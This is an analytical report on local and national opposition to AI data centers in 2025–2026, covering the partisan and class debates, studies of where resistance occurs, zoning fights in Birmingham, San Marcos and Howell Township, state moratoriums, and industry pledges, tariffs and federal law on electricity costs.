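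Some Republicans and Democrats have raised similar concerns about concentrated power. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, warned of "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent". Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said the big technology companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy." Both quotations appear in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

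Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made a more practical complaint. Wachtel's *The Data-Center Panic Is Overblown* quotes him mocking the idea of building a data center to "charge you more because we want to do videos". The remark combines an objection to higher bills with the suspicion that AI isn't very useful, and it doesn't depend on a theory of who runs the economy.

Republicans have also backed pauses. Representative Nancy Mace supported one for South Carolina, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to freeze grid approvals for data centers until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Heffernan (2026) reported that the conservative group Humans First was planning a nationwide protest for July 18.

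Politicians seem to have responded to the anger more than they created it. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan, hadn't planned to campaign on data centers but took up the issue because voters kept raising it, according to WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*. Companies had proposed four data centers in the district since Lawrence entered the race.

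### Buck, Regunberg and the class question

In April 2026, two writers in Jacobin disagreed about whether the movement helps working people. Holly Jean Buck, a sociologist and former Department of Energy employee, called a moratorium "a terrible idea" in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). Buck wrote that the campaigns use NIMBY tactics, such as local opposition and red tape. People want a moratorium because they hope to stop the concentration of wealth, Buck wrote, but a moratorium would probably make that concentration worse.

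One way this could happen is through the price of computing. If nobody can build new data centers, the companies that already own them face less competition, and poorer users may be unable to afford the best AI tools. Two executives of the surveillance technology company Palantir made a similar argument in The Washington Post. The argument may be right despite its source, but it depends on owners passing lower costs on to users, and on AI tools being worth more to poor people than what their towns give up.

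Aaron Regunberg, who works on climate accountability at the consumer group Public Citizen, replied three days later in Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), arguing that the local fights were forming "the kind of working-class coalition" that the left had long hoped for. Regunberg saw a moratorium as the only available leverage for forcing democratic control over AI, not as the goal itself. The article's examples included a crowded recreation center in El Paso, Texas, but also suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan, who aren't obviously working class.

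Others on the left rejected both positions. WSWS (2026), a Trotskyist website, objected that moratoriums "would not touch the wealth of the oligarchy" and would leave ownership of AI unchanged.

Buck and Regunberg disagreed about whether a moratorium would help working people and about who takes part in the movement. The first question depends on what happens to prices, jobs and regulation during the pause, and nobody has good evidence on that. The second is easier to study, but the anecdotes conflict. According to a newspaper column that Low (2026) reposted, the mayor of Shelbyville, Indiana, was recorded describing local opponents as poor people who live in "shitty houses". But for *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley*, Quart (2026) met opponents in Loudoun County who were in their 50s and 60s and had mostly joined to protect their homes and "exclusive private communities". Some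 refused to criticize AI at all.

Jessica Medeiros, one of the Loudoun activists, lives down the street from the Vantage data center in Sterling and works as a pretrial officer with juvenile offenders, which is not an elite job. Quart sees data centers as a symbol of "the rise of the tech oligarchs", but the neighbors may not share that view.

Local Democratic Socialists helped fight Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona, and even their co-chair, Lee Ziesche, said that "the number-one thing" was water, according to Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026).

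### Holtzman's numbers

Buck had blamed educated middle-class people for much of the resistance but admitted that nobody had studied the question rigorously. Geoff Holtzman, a bioethicist and data scientist, ran a "non-rigorous" study during two basketball playoff games. In *Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare* (2026), he matched 1,479 operating, proposed or canceled data centers to census tracts, the neighborhoods that the Census Bureau uses for statistics.

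Holtzman found that 19.0 percent of projects in the poorest neighborhoods met resistance, compared with 3.8 percent in the richest. Median household incomes ranged from $8,000 to $72,000 in the poorest group and from $133,000 to $250,000 in the richest, according to TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers*. Developers canceled or suspended 28.2 percent of the projects that met resistance and 5.2 percent of those that didn't.

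The income gap may partly reflect which data centers Holtzman counted. In the original analysis, 16.5 percent of projects still in the pipeline and 58.5 percent of canceled or suspended ones had met resistance. Combined with Holtzman's other figures, these rates imply that about 20 percent of all proposals met resistance. That is higher than the rate in any income group, which would be impossible if the groups contained only those proposals, so the income comparison probably includes data centers that were already operating.

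This matters because operating data centers are in richer places, and developers built many of them before there was much opposition. If 20 percent of proposals met resistance at every income level, the recorded rate would be only 4 percent in a rich area where four out of five data centers were already operating and had never met resistance. That is almost exactly Holtzman's figure for the richest neighborhoods, though the real mix of operating and proposed data centers there may be different.

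Rural location could also explain some of the gap. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) covers 5,105 data center campuses and finds that planned ones are going to census tracts with about a fifth of the population density of tracts without data centers. Incomes rise as density falls from inner cities to suburbs, but they fall again in the most sparsely populated places. A farming community that objects to losing land or water would therefore often appear in Holtzman's data as a poor neighborhood resisting a data center.

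Project size is a third possibility. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues put the average size of data centers at 21 MW for those that opened between 2010 and 2023, and around 100 MW for those opening between 2024 and 2030. If the largest projects go to cheap rural land, residents there may be reacting to much bigger proposals than residents of rich suburbs faced. Holtzman's percentages can't separate the effect of income from that of size or location. Doing so would require comparing similar projects, proposed in the same year, in places with similar density but different incomes.

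These data also count only documented resistance. By-right projects in Loudoun needed no hearing, and wealthy homeowners can sometimes have a lawyer or a well-connected friend stop a project before it becomes news. Both would make rich areas seem to resist less than they do. Resistance could also be undercounted in poor rural counties that have no local newspaper, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

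The cancellation figures have a similar weakness, because opponents may concentrate on projects already in trouble and reporters are more likely to look into a fight that ends in a cancellation. Opposition probably still has some effect, since elected officials often vote a project down after a crowded hearing. But many projects fail for other reasons, as over 40 percent of those canceled or suspended had no recorded pushback.

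The analysis is decent evidence against the claim that people fight data centers only in rich, educated places. It is weak evidence that poor people lead the movement, because a neighborhood's median income doesn't show which residents went to meetings.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that, unlike many other unwelcome facilities, data centers are not systematically located in areas with lower incomes, more poverty or more nonwhite residents. In Holtzman's data, the median income was $105,000 in neighborhoods with operating data centers, about 30 percent above the national figure, and $89,000 where companies had proposed new ones, still slightly above it. The two groups of neighborhoods differ more in education. Those with operating data centers have one and a half times the national share of college graduates, while those with proposed or canceled ones have 10 to 20 percent less than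 the national share. So developers have moved from well-off, highly educated suburbs to places that are closer to average in income and less educated.

### Is someone manufacturing the anger?

Some Republicans and people in the technology industry blame a Chinese influence campaign for the opposition to data centers. Garimella thinks foreign actors are "almost certainly" amplifying some of it, as they do with most divisive American issues, and cites reports by NPR and The Hill as confirmation. But Garimella sees no good evidence that foreign accounts drive the movement.

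In the Ford School's *Green: "Antagonism toward data centers is real and organic"* (2026), Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, invites doubters to attend a town hall and see that the people there live in the community. He attributes their anger partly to "class politics", saying that the benefits go to technology companies and billionaires. He also argues that if China could change opinion across nearly all of American society, it would probably use that power on something more important than data centers.

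The town halls are the stronger argument. Residents may still have picked up false claims online, and Quart cites a count of 640,000 people in Facebook groups opposed to data centers, where such claims could easily spread. But fake accounts can't explain why residents of two Northern Virginia neighborhoods complained to their counties about noise in 2021 and 2022, long before data centers were a national issue. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution calls the opposition "a real grassroots movement" in NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), for which reporters visited several of the places concerned.

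National organizations help local opponents, mostly openly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, publishes an organizing guide, *The Problem of Data Centers*, and Local Progress gives technical and policy advice to local officials. This is ordinary political organizing and doesn't mean these opponents are insincere.

Some of the best-documented funding is on the industry's side. According to Brookings, a political fund called Leading the Future started with $140 million to support pro-AI candidates, reportedly including $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This doesn't show who funds the opposition, but it helps explain why Sun kept meeting people on both sides who thought their opponents had been bought.

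### Permits as leverage

Garimella argues instead that the anger has settled on data centers because they give people a practical way to object to technology companies. For twenty years, those companies changed how people live without needing their consent, and people who disliked the results had no such option. A data center needs land, zoning and permits, all of which local people can influence. The organizer Astra Taylor calls this an "industry chokepoint" in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*.

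Garimella thinks the industry is stuck because it can't show most people what AI is worth without more computing power, can't get that power without local consent, and can't get consent until people see what AI is worth. Data centers also lack the local defenders that a factory has, because so few residents depend on them for work.

*Data Centers Are the Enemy We've All Been Waiting For*, a column in The New Republic, argues that climate change, monopoly and job losses are too big for most people to do anything about, but a proposed data center has an address and a hearing date. This would explain why people who care about very different things attend the same hearings.

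Garimella's argument is weak where it infers, from the finding that data centers hadn't raised electricity bills much through 2024, that the real anger must come from somewhere else. People can be sincerely angry about a cost they have misjudged, and in PJM's territory the cost has been real since June 2025. Leverage explains why people act on their dislike at a zoning meeting better than it explains the dislike itself, and it can't easily explain why so many also oppose data centers in states where they have no say.

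Opponents also have less leverage than it seems. By Holtzman's count, almost three-quarters of the projects that met resistance were still going ahead. *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) reports that town leaders say they are powerless to stop data centers, and that residents who tried to recall officials over their votes have struggled to get the recalls on the ballot. In Tucson, a thousand people came to a meeting about Project Blue in the summer of 2025, and the city council unanimously refused to annex the land. A year later, Ziesche said, "We really thought we had won."

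If a town refuses a permit, the developer can try the next county, so the refusal doesn't reduce anyone's fortune unless other towns refuse too. Liu (2026), in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, argues that underfunded local governments are no match for these companies. If Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues are right about where data centers are going, more decisions will fall to thinly populated places, which often have the smallest planning staffs.

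## 2026: zoning fights and local moratoria

On October 1, 2025, Alabama ADC Holdings began buying land in a corporate park in Oxmoor Valley, a part of Birmingham, Alabama. It paid a university, a bank and a steel company about $90 million in all. The buyer was an affiliate of Nebius, the Dutch firm behind the Vineland data center, and Nebius had not yet announced plans to build there, according to WBHM's *Battle against Oxmoor Valley data center fizzles but residents left with concerns* (2026).

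The developer usually decides when residents find out about a project. In Birmingham, the city was already working on a pause when Nebius applied to build.

### Birmingham, Alabama

Most of the dates below come from WBHM. Bowser reported the March 3 vote in The Birmingham Times, and Alabama Political Reporter's *Birmingham approves data center ordinance, facing public's criticism* (2026) covered the last one.

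| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | Nebius's affiliate starts buying land |
| December 16 | The city council proposes a nine-month pause on new data center applications |
| January 9, 2026 | Nebius first contacts the president of the neighborhood association |
| January 13 | The council hears from the public and sends the pause to a committee |
| January 26 | Nebius applies to build a 300 MW data center |
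| February 9 | At a neighborhood meeting, more than 100 residents vote against supporting the project |
| March 3 | The council unanimously adopts a 180-day pause that exempts Nebius |
| March 26 | Residents object to the project for nearly five hours at the zoning board |
| April 9 | The city attorney concludes that Nebius doesn't need the board's approval |
| June 9 | The council adopts permanent rules by 6 votes to 3 |

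The city had already zoned the site, a former bank operations center, for data centers, so Nebius needed no rezoning. But it seemed to need special permission for a substation and a switching station. The zoning board voted on both in February, and its members left believing they had approved the substation and refused the switching station. The city attorney later told them both requests had failed because each needed four votes out of five. The attorney then decided that neither structure met the city's definition of a utility substation, so the votes didn't matter.

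The 13 days between the January hearing and Nebius's application may have mattered more. Most of the residents and organizations who spoke at that hearing supported a pause, according to BirminghamWatch's *Birmingham Leaders Weigh 180-Day Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). If the council had adopted one that day, Nebius would have applied too late to avoid it. The pause might only have delayed the project, since Nebius owned the land and the zoning allowed a data center. Once the application was in, Mayor Randall Woodfin said, the city couldn't apply new rules to it. Birmingham had tried that twice with other projects and lost both lawsuits.

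At the March zoning hearing, residents asked about noise, water, energy use, property values, and what would happen to the site if Nebius left. They complained that the city and the company had told them too little beforehand. Nebius said it would provide more than 100 jobs and about $80 million for city and county schools. An Alabama Power executive said the utility had agreed not to raise rates because of the project through 2027. But Nebius plans to finish the data center in 2028, so that promise will expire before the utility has to supply the full 300 MW, about twice what all of Birmingham's households use.

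The permanent rules keep the largest data centers at least 500 feet from residential districts and require noise studies before and after construction. But the council dropped a draft requirement that each of these projects get a special exception, which would have meant a public hearing. Birmingham therefore ended its pause by allowing these data centers by right if they meet the standards, a year after Loudoun County abolished by-right approval. More than 50 speakers asked for changes, and most wanted the hearings back. Council members said they couldn't wait, because Nebius could otherwise expand before any rules applied.

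### San Marcos, Texas

In San Marcos, south of Austin, the data center developer needed the council to change the land's designation, so residents had a vote they could try to influence. Bobby Levinski of the Data Center Action Coalition told The Austin Chronicle that zoning was "the one point where communities still have an ability to say 'No.'"

Highlander SM One, a Fort Worth company, proposed a $1.5 billion San Marcos data center with five buildings of about 76 MW each on 200 acres beside a power station. The city had approved single-family houses for the site in 2022, but nobody built them, according to the Hays Free Press article *Proposed San Marcos data center stalled amid concerns* (2026).

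In August 2025 the council voted 5 to 2 for the project, but it needed six votes because the planning commission had recommended against it. The landowners applied again in October. This time the commission backed them 6 to 2 after nearly eight hours of discussion, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *$1.5B data center moves forward to council* (2026). A simple majority of the council would now be enough to approve the project.

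The San Marcos City Council took up the project again on February 17, 2026, and voted 5 to 2 against it after 2 a.m. the next morning. GovTech's *San Marcos Data Center Loses Key Vote as Hundreds Pack City Hall* reports that the meeting lasted nearly nine hours. Public comment took more than four hours. Texas Public Radio's *San Marcos City Council blocks proposed data center* (2026) reports that 125 people signed up for the general comment period and 57 for the public hearing.

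Most speakers were worried about water, which the county had been short of for years. Jessica Bunting, a resident, said the data center's 75,000 gallons a day would equal what 915 people use. Speakers who brought up electricity were mainly concerned about supply. Virginia Parker, who runs the San Marcos River Foundation, said the state's grid operator would end up expanding the grid for data centers "and not for the residents." Dozens of union construction workers came to support the project because the developer had promised to use union labor.

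Five days earlier, the city council in Round Rock, on the other side of Austin, had unanimously approved a 75 MW data center after hours of objections. Its developer promised to use no more than 400,000 gallons of water a year, compared with more than 25 million for the San Marcos project. The lower water use may explain the different result, though the Round Rock project was also a fifth of the size.

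Highlander could have applied again after six months. In June the San Marcos council voted 4 to 3 to define data centers in its zoning code and ban them throughout the city, the first such ban in Texas, according to *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* (Ma, 2026). No data center proposals were pending in the city at the time, but at least two data centers were planned just outside it, where the ban doesn't apply and Hays County can't impose its own.

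### Howell Township, Michigan

Developers in Howell Township dropped their request to rezone about 1,000 acres of farmland for a $1 billion data center before it came to a vote. They wouldn't say which company the data center was for, but a township trustee told Solis and King (2025) that it was Meta. Officials expected $20 million to $30 million a year in tax revenue, ClickOnDetroit (2025) reported.

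Residents at several meetings raised concerns about noise, pollution, water use and strain on the electricity supply. "Just retired and now I got me a data center," Richie Kamenski told WXYZ (2025).

On November 20, 2025, the township board adopted a six-month moratorium, which it could waive. The Livingston Post gave conflicting accounts of what the moratorium covered. *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* reported that it stopped the township from processing the pending application, while *Data center opponents say rezoning request withdrawal gives control back to township* reported that it applied only to future ones. The developers withdrew their rezoning request shortly before the board was due to vote on December 8. The township treasurer wrote that they had done so "while the Township works on regulations around data centers", according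 to Rajkovic (2025), in *Developers Withdraw Re-Zoning Application for Proposed Data Center in Howell Twp*. The developers' spokesperson wouldn't tell Planet Detroit (2025) whether they planned to come back.

By the fall of 2026, some Michigan officials were rejecting data centers before they had a proposal to vote on. In October, developers said they were exploring a site in Delhi Township, south of Lansing. Within days, local officials urged them to "cease all efforts" (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*). By November 10, the $10 billion project was no longer under consideration (Roth, 2026, *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project*). Earlier in October, however, the planning commission of Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, approved the site plan for a 1,000 MW Google data center, clearing the project's last major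 permitting hurdle (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*).

Opposition can also leave residents with a larger project than they might otherwise have had. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, developers dropped their revised plans after months of protest, including a smaller version proposed a month earlier. They said they would instead build the 1.5 million square feet the township had already approved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

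### Bills, housing and owners at the hearings

In these three places, the reported complaints were mainly about water, noise and the electricity supply. Concern about energy bills was clearest in Birmingham, where the utility promised that rates wouldn't rise and city staff said the concern was part of the reason for the new rules. The housing concern there was that homes would lose value. In San Marcos, where the site could have held houses, the speakers quoted in the local press talked about water and open space.

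Few speakers attacked billionaires or technology companies by name. One San Marcos resident asked whether the city valued "natural resources for people, not AI". At a press conference on the site, Si Frede of the Data Center Action Coalition mocked "a man who fancies himself the owner of this land", apparently meaning a local landowner. In Howell, residents didn't officially know who the owner would be. Reporters choose whom to quote, so these remarks don't show how common each view was, but they are closer to what opponents told Gallup than to the oligarchy argument.

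Some meetings have turned violent. In Memphis, where Elon Musk's company runs the Colossus data center, an October 2026 meeting about a proposed 18-month pause on new data centers led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall, according to Gainor and Reiss (2026, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*). Two weeks later, the pause failed in a 6-to-6 council vote, and the council passed a 135-day halt instead (West Kentucky Star, *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*).

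### 603 restrictions

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) provides the most complete count of local moratoriums and other restrictions on data centers. Jason Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, combined four public sources into a list of 2,191 data center projects and matched it to an inventory of local restrictions. He found 603 restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 from 2017 through 2024.

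That is about one county in seven, though a restriction by a single township puts its whole county on the list, and many restrictions are temporary. The inventory's systematic search took place between May and July 2026, so it may have missed some older measures that had already lapsed. The inventory also marks 234 of its 603 records as needing a check against the original source.

Most of the 445 counties had no data center project on record.

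| Projects in the county when it adopted its first restriction | Counties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded at any time | 256 | 57.5% |
| At least one already known | 147 | 33.0% |
| Order of events unclear | 33 | 7.4% |
| Recorded only afterward | 9 | 2.0% |

Miklian interprets this as officials preparing for proposals that might come. That is probably right for many of them, because they had watched fights elsewhere and could copy another town's ordinance. Others may have been reacting to a proposal that never reached a public database, which is likely when developers keep projects secret. Counties with a recorded project were still much more likely to adopt a restriction, with 27 percent doing so compared with 10 percent of the rest.

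Counties are more likely to adopt a first restriction on data centers soon after a project is announced. Miklian compared 274 counties where he could date the first announcement with 2,507 that had no project. In the month of the announcement and the five months after it, a county's chance of adopting its first restriction was 1.76 percentage points per month higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase shrank to 0.38 points per month over the next six months. The average chance across the whole study was about 0.1 percent a month, so the early increase is large. Still, only 33 of the 274 counties adopted their first restriction in the first six months.

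### Local news and shared opposition groups

Residents can act early only if they know about a project, and local newspapers and broadcasters seem to help them find out. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had covered it in 60 percent of counties with at least three local news outlets and in 40 percent of those with fewer. In 15 counties, journalists gave the date of an upcoming meeting, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties.

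Protest was also more common in counties with coverage. Miklian found recorded citizen action by the month of the announcement in 22 of 95 counties with coverage and 9 of 96 without it. Over the following five months, counties adopted restrictions at similar rates with coverage (11 of 82) and without it (10 of 82). Miklian nevertheless writes in the abstract that access to local media triggers more successful resistance, a much stronger claim than these figures support.

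The evidence that restrictions spread through opposition groups is suggestive but thin. When a county adopted a restriction, Miklian looked at other counties where the same group was active and counted their first restrictions over the next three months. Neighboring counties adopted a first restriction in 5 of 54 monthly observations and more distant ones did so in 14 of 202, compared with a usual rate of about 1 in 900. After he adjusted for state, month and other factors, the estimated increases were 5.8 and 1.4 percentage points a month, and both margins of error included zero. The data on groups are also poor. Language models checked 100 of the records against excerpts from their sources and found full support for the named group in only seven.

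Officials learn from each other. Several Texas cities contacted San Marcos about its ban, and Taylor Burge, a council member in Lockhart, described the exchanges to Ma as "a big game of telephone." Such exchanges could produce the same pattern without any opposition group spreading the idea from one county to the next.

### Do restrictions stop construction?

Miklian had both a county and an announcement date for 898 projects. For 110 of them, the county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of those 110 projects (16 percent) and 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

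Most of that gap comes from the age of the projects. Companies announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so developers had at most ten months to break ground on those. Suppose restrictions have no effect, and developers have started 10 percent of the projects announced in 2026 and 60 percent of older ones. A group with the same share of recent projects as the 110 would then have a start rate of about 21 percent, while a group in which only a fifth were recent would have a rate of 50 percent.

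To remove this effect, Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, which shrank the gap from 31 points to 7.9. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 16.8 points to an increase of 2 points, so restrictions may have prevented a lot of construction or none. Miklian writes that restrictions in the first six months are the most likely to halt a project, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

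The measure of which projects faced a restriction is also crude because it works by county, so a city's moratorium counts against a project ten miles outside the city. The Nebius data center in Independence, Missouri, counts as restricted even though the city's pause exempts it. Nebius had broken ground there by June, according to Evertiq's *Dutch firm Nebius breaks ground on AI factory in Missouri* (2026). Weakley's *Independence Guard Alliance files lawsuit to halt construction of Independence data center* (2026) reported that a residents' group sued in August to stop construction. Leaving that project out increases the estimated gap slightly, to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

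The evidence from cancellations is also inconclusive. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came first in eight cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both happened in the same month in the other six.

Miklian found that restrictions worked better where residents had not organized, the opposite of what he had expected. Developers had started 17 of the 71 projects in counties where opposition was recorded before the restriction, and 1 of the 39 in counties where it was not. After adjustment, projects in the first group were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have started than unrestricted ones, and those in the second were 20.2 percentage points less likely. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

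Protest probably doesn't help developers. Miklian suggests that residents often organize when a company files for permits, because they then have something definite to oppose. By that point, a moratorium on new applications comes too late, as it did in Birmingham. Many of the 39 projects may also have been speculative. A proposal with no permits, customer or power supply gives people little reason to protest, and it may never get built whatever the county does. The result also depends on very few cases. If developers had started four more of the 39 projects, the share would have been 13 percent instead of 3. Some counties with no recorded protest may also have had protests that nobody recorded.

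Longer follow-up would help more than better statistics, because only 15 of the restricted projects had been public for a full year when the study ended.

### Counting canceled projects

Clark and colleagues at Caltech counted at least 88 canceled projects between 2021 and May 2026. They present the number as a measure of political resistance but don't explain how they identified the projects or why each one failed. Miklian's 898 dated projects include 95 canceled for any reason, such as trouble with money or grid connections. Neither figure shows how many projects opponents stopped, since Holtzman's data showed that many projects fail without any recorded opposition.

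Data Center Watch instead tracks the investment that has been blocked or delayed. Delhi Township and San Marcos each count as one cancellation, but the Delhi Township project was worth more than six times as much in dollars, although its developers were still only exploring the site. A delayed project can open later, and a canceled one can return. The San Marcos project would have been added to a list of defeats in August 2025 and removed in October.

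### State moratoriums and state limits on towns

In 2026, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on the largest data centers, but Governor Mills vetoed it. According to Clark and colleagues, Mills would have signed a version that exempted a planned data center at a closed mill in the town of Jay. The town had already approved that project after struggling to find another use for the site. New York's governor ordered a statewide pause in July. By May, legislators in at least 18 states had introduced moratorium bills, many of which had stalled in committee.

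States can also limit what local governments may do. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had adopted their own bans and only one Texas county had. State law probably explains much of the difference. The Texas county was presumably Hill County, which a developer sued for $100 million. The county replaced its moratorium with a checklist for developers in June (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). Hood County dropped a proposed moratorium after Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator, asked the attorney general whether counties had the power to adopt one. Nearly half of the 248 data centers planned in Texas are outside city limits.

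Texas cities have more authority over land than counties do, but San Marcos may not be able to keep its ban. Bettencourt told Ma that it violates two state laws. One, passed in 2025, limits moratoriums on certain kinds of development to 180 days. The other, known as the Death Star law, bars cities from adopting rules that contradict state law. Land use experts told Ma that the first doesn't apply, because San Marcos changed its zoning instead of declaring a moratorium, but they were less sure about the second.

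Other Texas cities have tried to get a similar result without a ban. Lockhart allows data centers only in its two areas zoned for heavy industry. Kerrville requires developers to disclose how much water they will use. In October, San Antonio decided that its council must approve every new data center (Sundeen, 2026, *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center*).

Even general land use law can prevent a total ban. Hunter Garrison, a Birmingham official, told residents in June that the city had to allow any legal land use somewhere within its limits. A town can also be sued for rejecting a single project. Monroe Township, New Jersey, rejected a 1-million-square-foot data center after months of protest, and the developer sued soon afterward, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cost of defending such a case may be enough to make a small town settle for imposing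 conditions on data centers instead of refusing them. Burge said that Lockhart and Kerrville had avoided outright bans because they couldn't afford the lawsuits.

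## 2026: companies and governments offer to pay

A town that can't afford to ban data centers can still bargain over terms, and during 2026 companies increasingly offered terms themselves. Some promised that their data centers wouldn't raise anyone's bills. Others offered residents money to accept a site, which compensates them for harm instead of preventing it.

### Promises about electricity bills

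In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to charge its data centers enough to cover the cost of serving them, including any new infrastructure. It also promised to replenish more water than it used and not to ask towns for property tax breaks. The tax promise was unusual because counties had competed for years to attract data centers, but it didn't apply to state sales tax exemptions.

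Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, followed in February. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, and to bring new power plants online to match their demand. Until those plants were running, it would estimate how much its demand had raised other customers' prices and cover the increase.

This last promise addresses the main way data centers have raised bills in PJM, which is by raising the capacity price. PJM's latest auction covered roughly 138,000 MW, so if one company's demand raised the price by $1 per megawatt-day, customers would together pay about $50 million more a year, and the company's own bill would include only a small part of that. But someone has to estimate how much lower the price would have been without the company, and the company has a reason to prefer a low estimate.

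On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centers and to pay for the lines and other delivery upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and infrastructure brought online for them even if they didn't use it. The other two commitments were to hire and train local people and to make backup generators available during shortages "whenever possible".

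The pledge has no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs won't raise household costs, but they also "voluntarily negotiate" the rates that are supposed to prevent an increase. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised the pledge's "voluntary nature", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

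The pledge also covers less than the guarantee. A company could pay for its own power plant and lines, and everyone else's bills could still rise if the plant opened two years after the data center. If new supply arrives on time, the effect on prices should be small, but PJM has so far attracted few new plants.

Keeping a promise about bills can make a data center worse for the people who live near it. At the signing, xAI committed to develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main supply for its supercomputer, which would reduce its demand on the grid. But people near the company's power plant in Mississippi already complain about the turbines.

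### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff turns part of such a promise into an enforceable contract. It is a set of electricity terms that a state commission approves for very large customers, mainly to stop a utility from building for a data center that never arrives or uses less power than requested.

Ohio's utility commission approved one of the best-known data center tariffs in July 2025, for the utility AEP Ohio. It applies to new data centers larger than 25 MW. Each must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. The developer must show it can afford this, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project or can't meet its obligations.

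Suppose a data center signs up for 100 MW at a hypothetical $5,000 per megawatt per month. If it uses only 40 MW, it would normally pay $200,000 a month. Under the minimum payment it owes $425,000, so other customers pay for much less of the unused equipment.

The tariff also discouraged speculative requests for power. AEP Ohio had received requests for more than 30,000 MW, but after the rules took effect, developers kept only about 13,000 MW of them. Fewer speculative requests could also help customers elsewhere, because PJM buys capacity based on forecasts that include unbuilt data centers.

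It leaves several costs uncovered, though. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own the power plants, so the minimum payment covers wires but not generation. A data center can meet every term of its contract while its demand raises the market price that Ohio households pay for power. PJM also spreads some transmission costs across many utilities, and a line can last decades longer than a 12-year contract. Virginia's new rate class for Dominion's largest customers, which starts in 2027, goes further by requiring 14-year contracts and minimum payments of 85 percent for wires and 60 percent for generation. But even these terms don't compensate other customers for a higher market price.

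Tariffs of this kind are spreading, but Martucci (2026) reported in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that public backlash, changing state policies and the way utilities make money were complicating them. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to turn away a customer who needs a new substation.

### From a pledge to a law

In July the administration expanded the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power companies, according to the EPA (2026). More than 200 firms had signed by then (Moon, 2026, *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*). One of them was Duke Energy, and North Carolina's governor and attorney general promptly asked it to turn the pledge into enforceable protections for its customers there (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center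 pledge legally binding*). Officials can therefore make some use of a voluntary promise by quoting it to the company in a rate case.

The House passed a Ratepayer Protection Act in September. A committee had already narrowed the bill, an earlier version of which could have applied to projects with a peak demand of 100 MW or more, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Google and Microsoft supported the bill. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing with large-load tariffs.

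On December 3, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broader law on energy permits that includes binding federal rules for data center costs. It bars utilities from charging other customers for the generation, storage, transmission and distribution costs tied to a data center, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Data centers can get cheaper transmission if they accept less reliable service. Accounts differ on whether the law covers existing data centers. Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) refers to new AI data centers, while Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, said it covered "current and future" ones, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including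 data centers* (2026).

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the law would make sure that nearby communities don't see higher electricity prices. That probably overstates the law's effect, which depends on which costs regulators decide are "tied to" a data center. Regulators can easily assign the cost of a substation built for one data center to that data center's owner, but it is harder to assign a rise in the price of power across 13 states.

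The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has three months to propose a rule on this and another year to finish it, so the final rule may not come until March 2028. The commission lost more than a tenth of its staff in 2025, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, intends to help "refine and improve upon" the provisions (Camacho and Tamborrino, 2026, *Congress notched the permitting reform win*). States keep their authority over retail rates, so the effect on households may vary by state.

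### DTE's offer in Michigan

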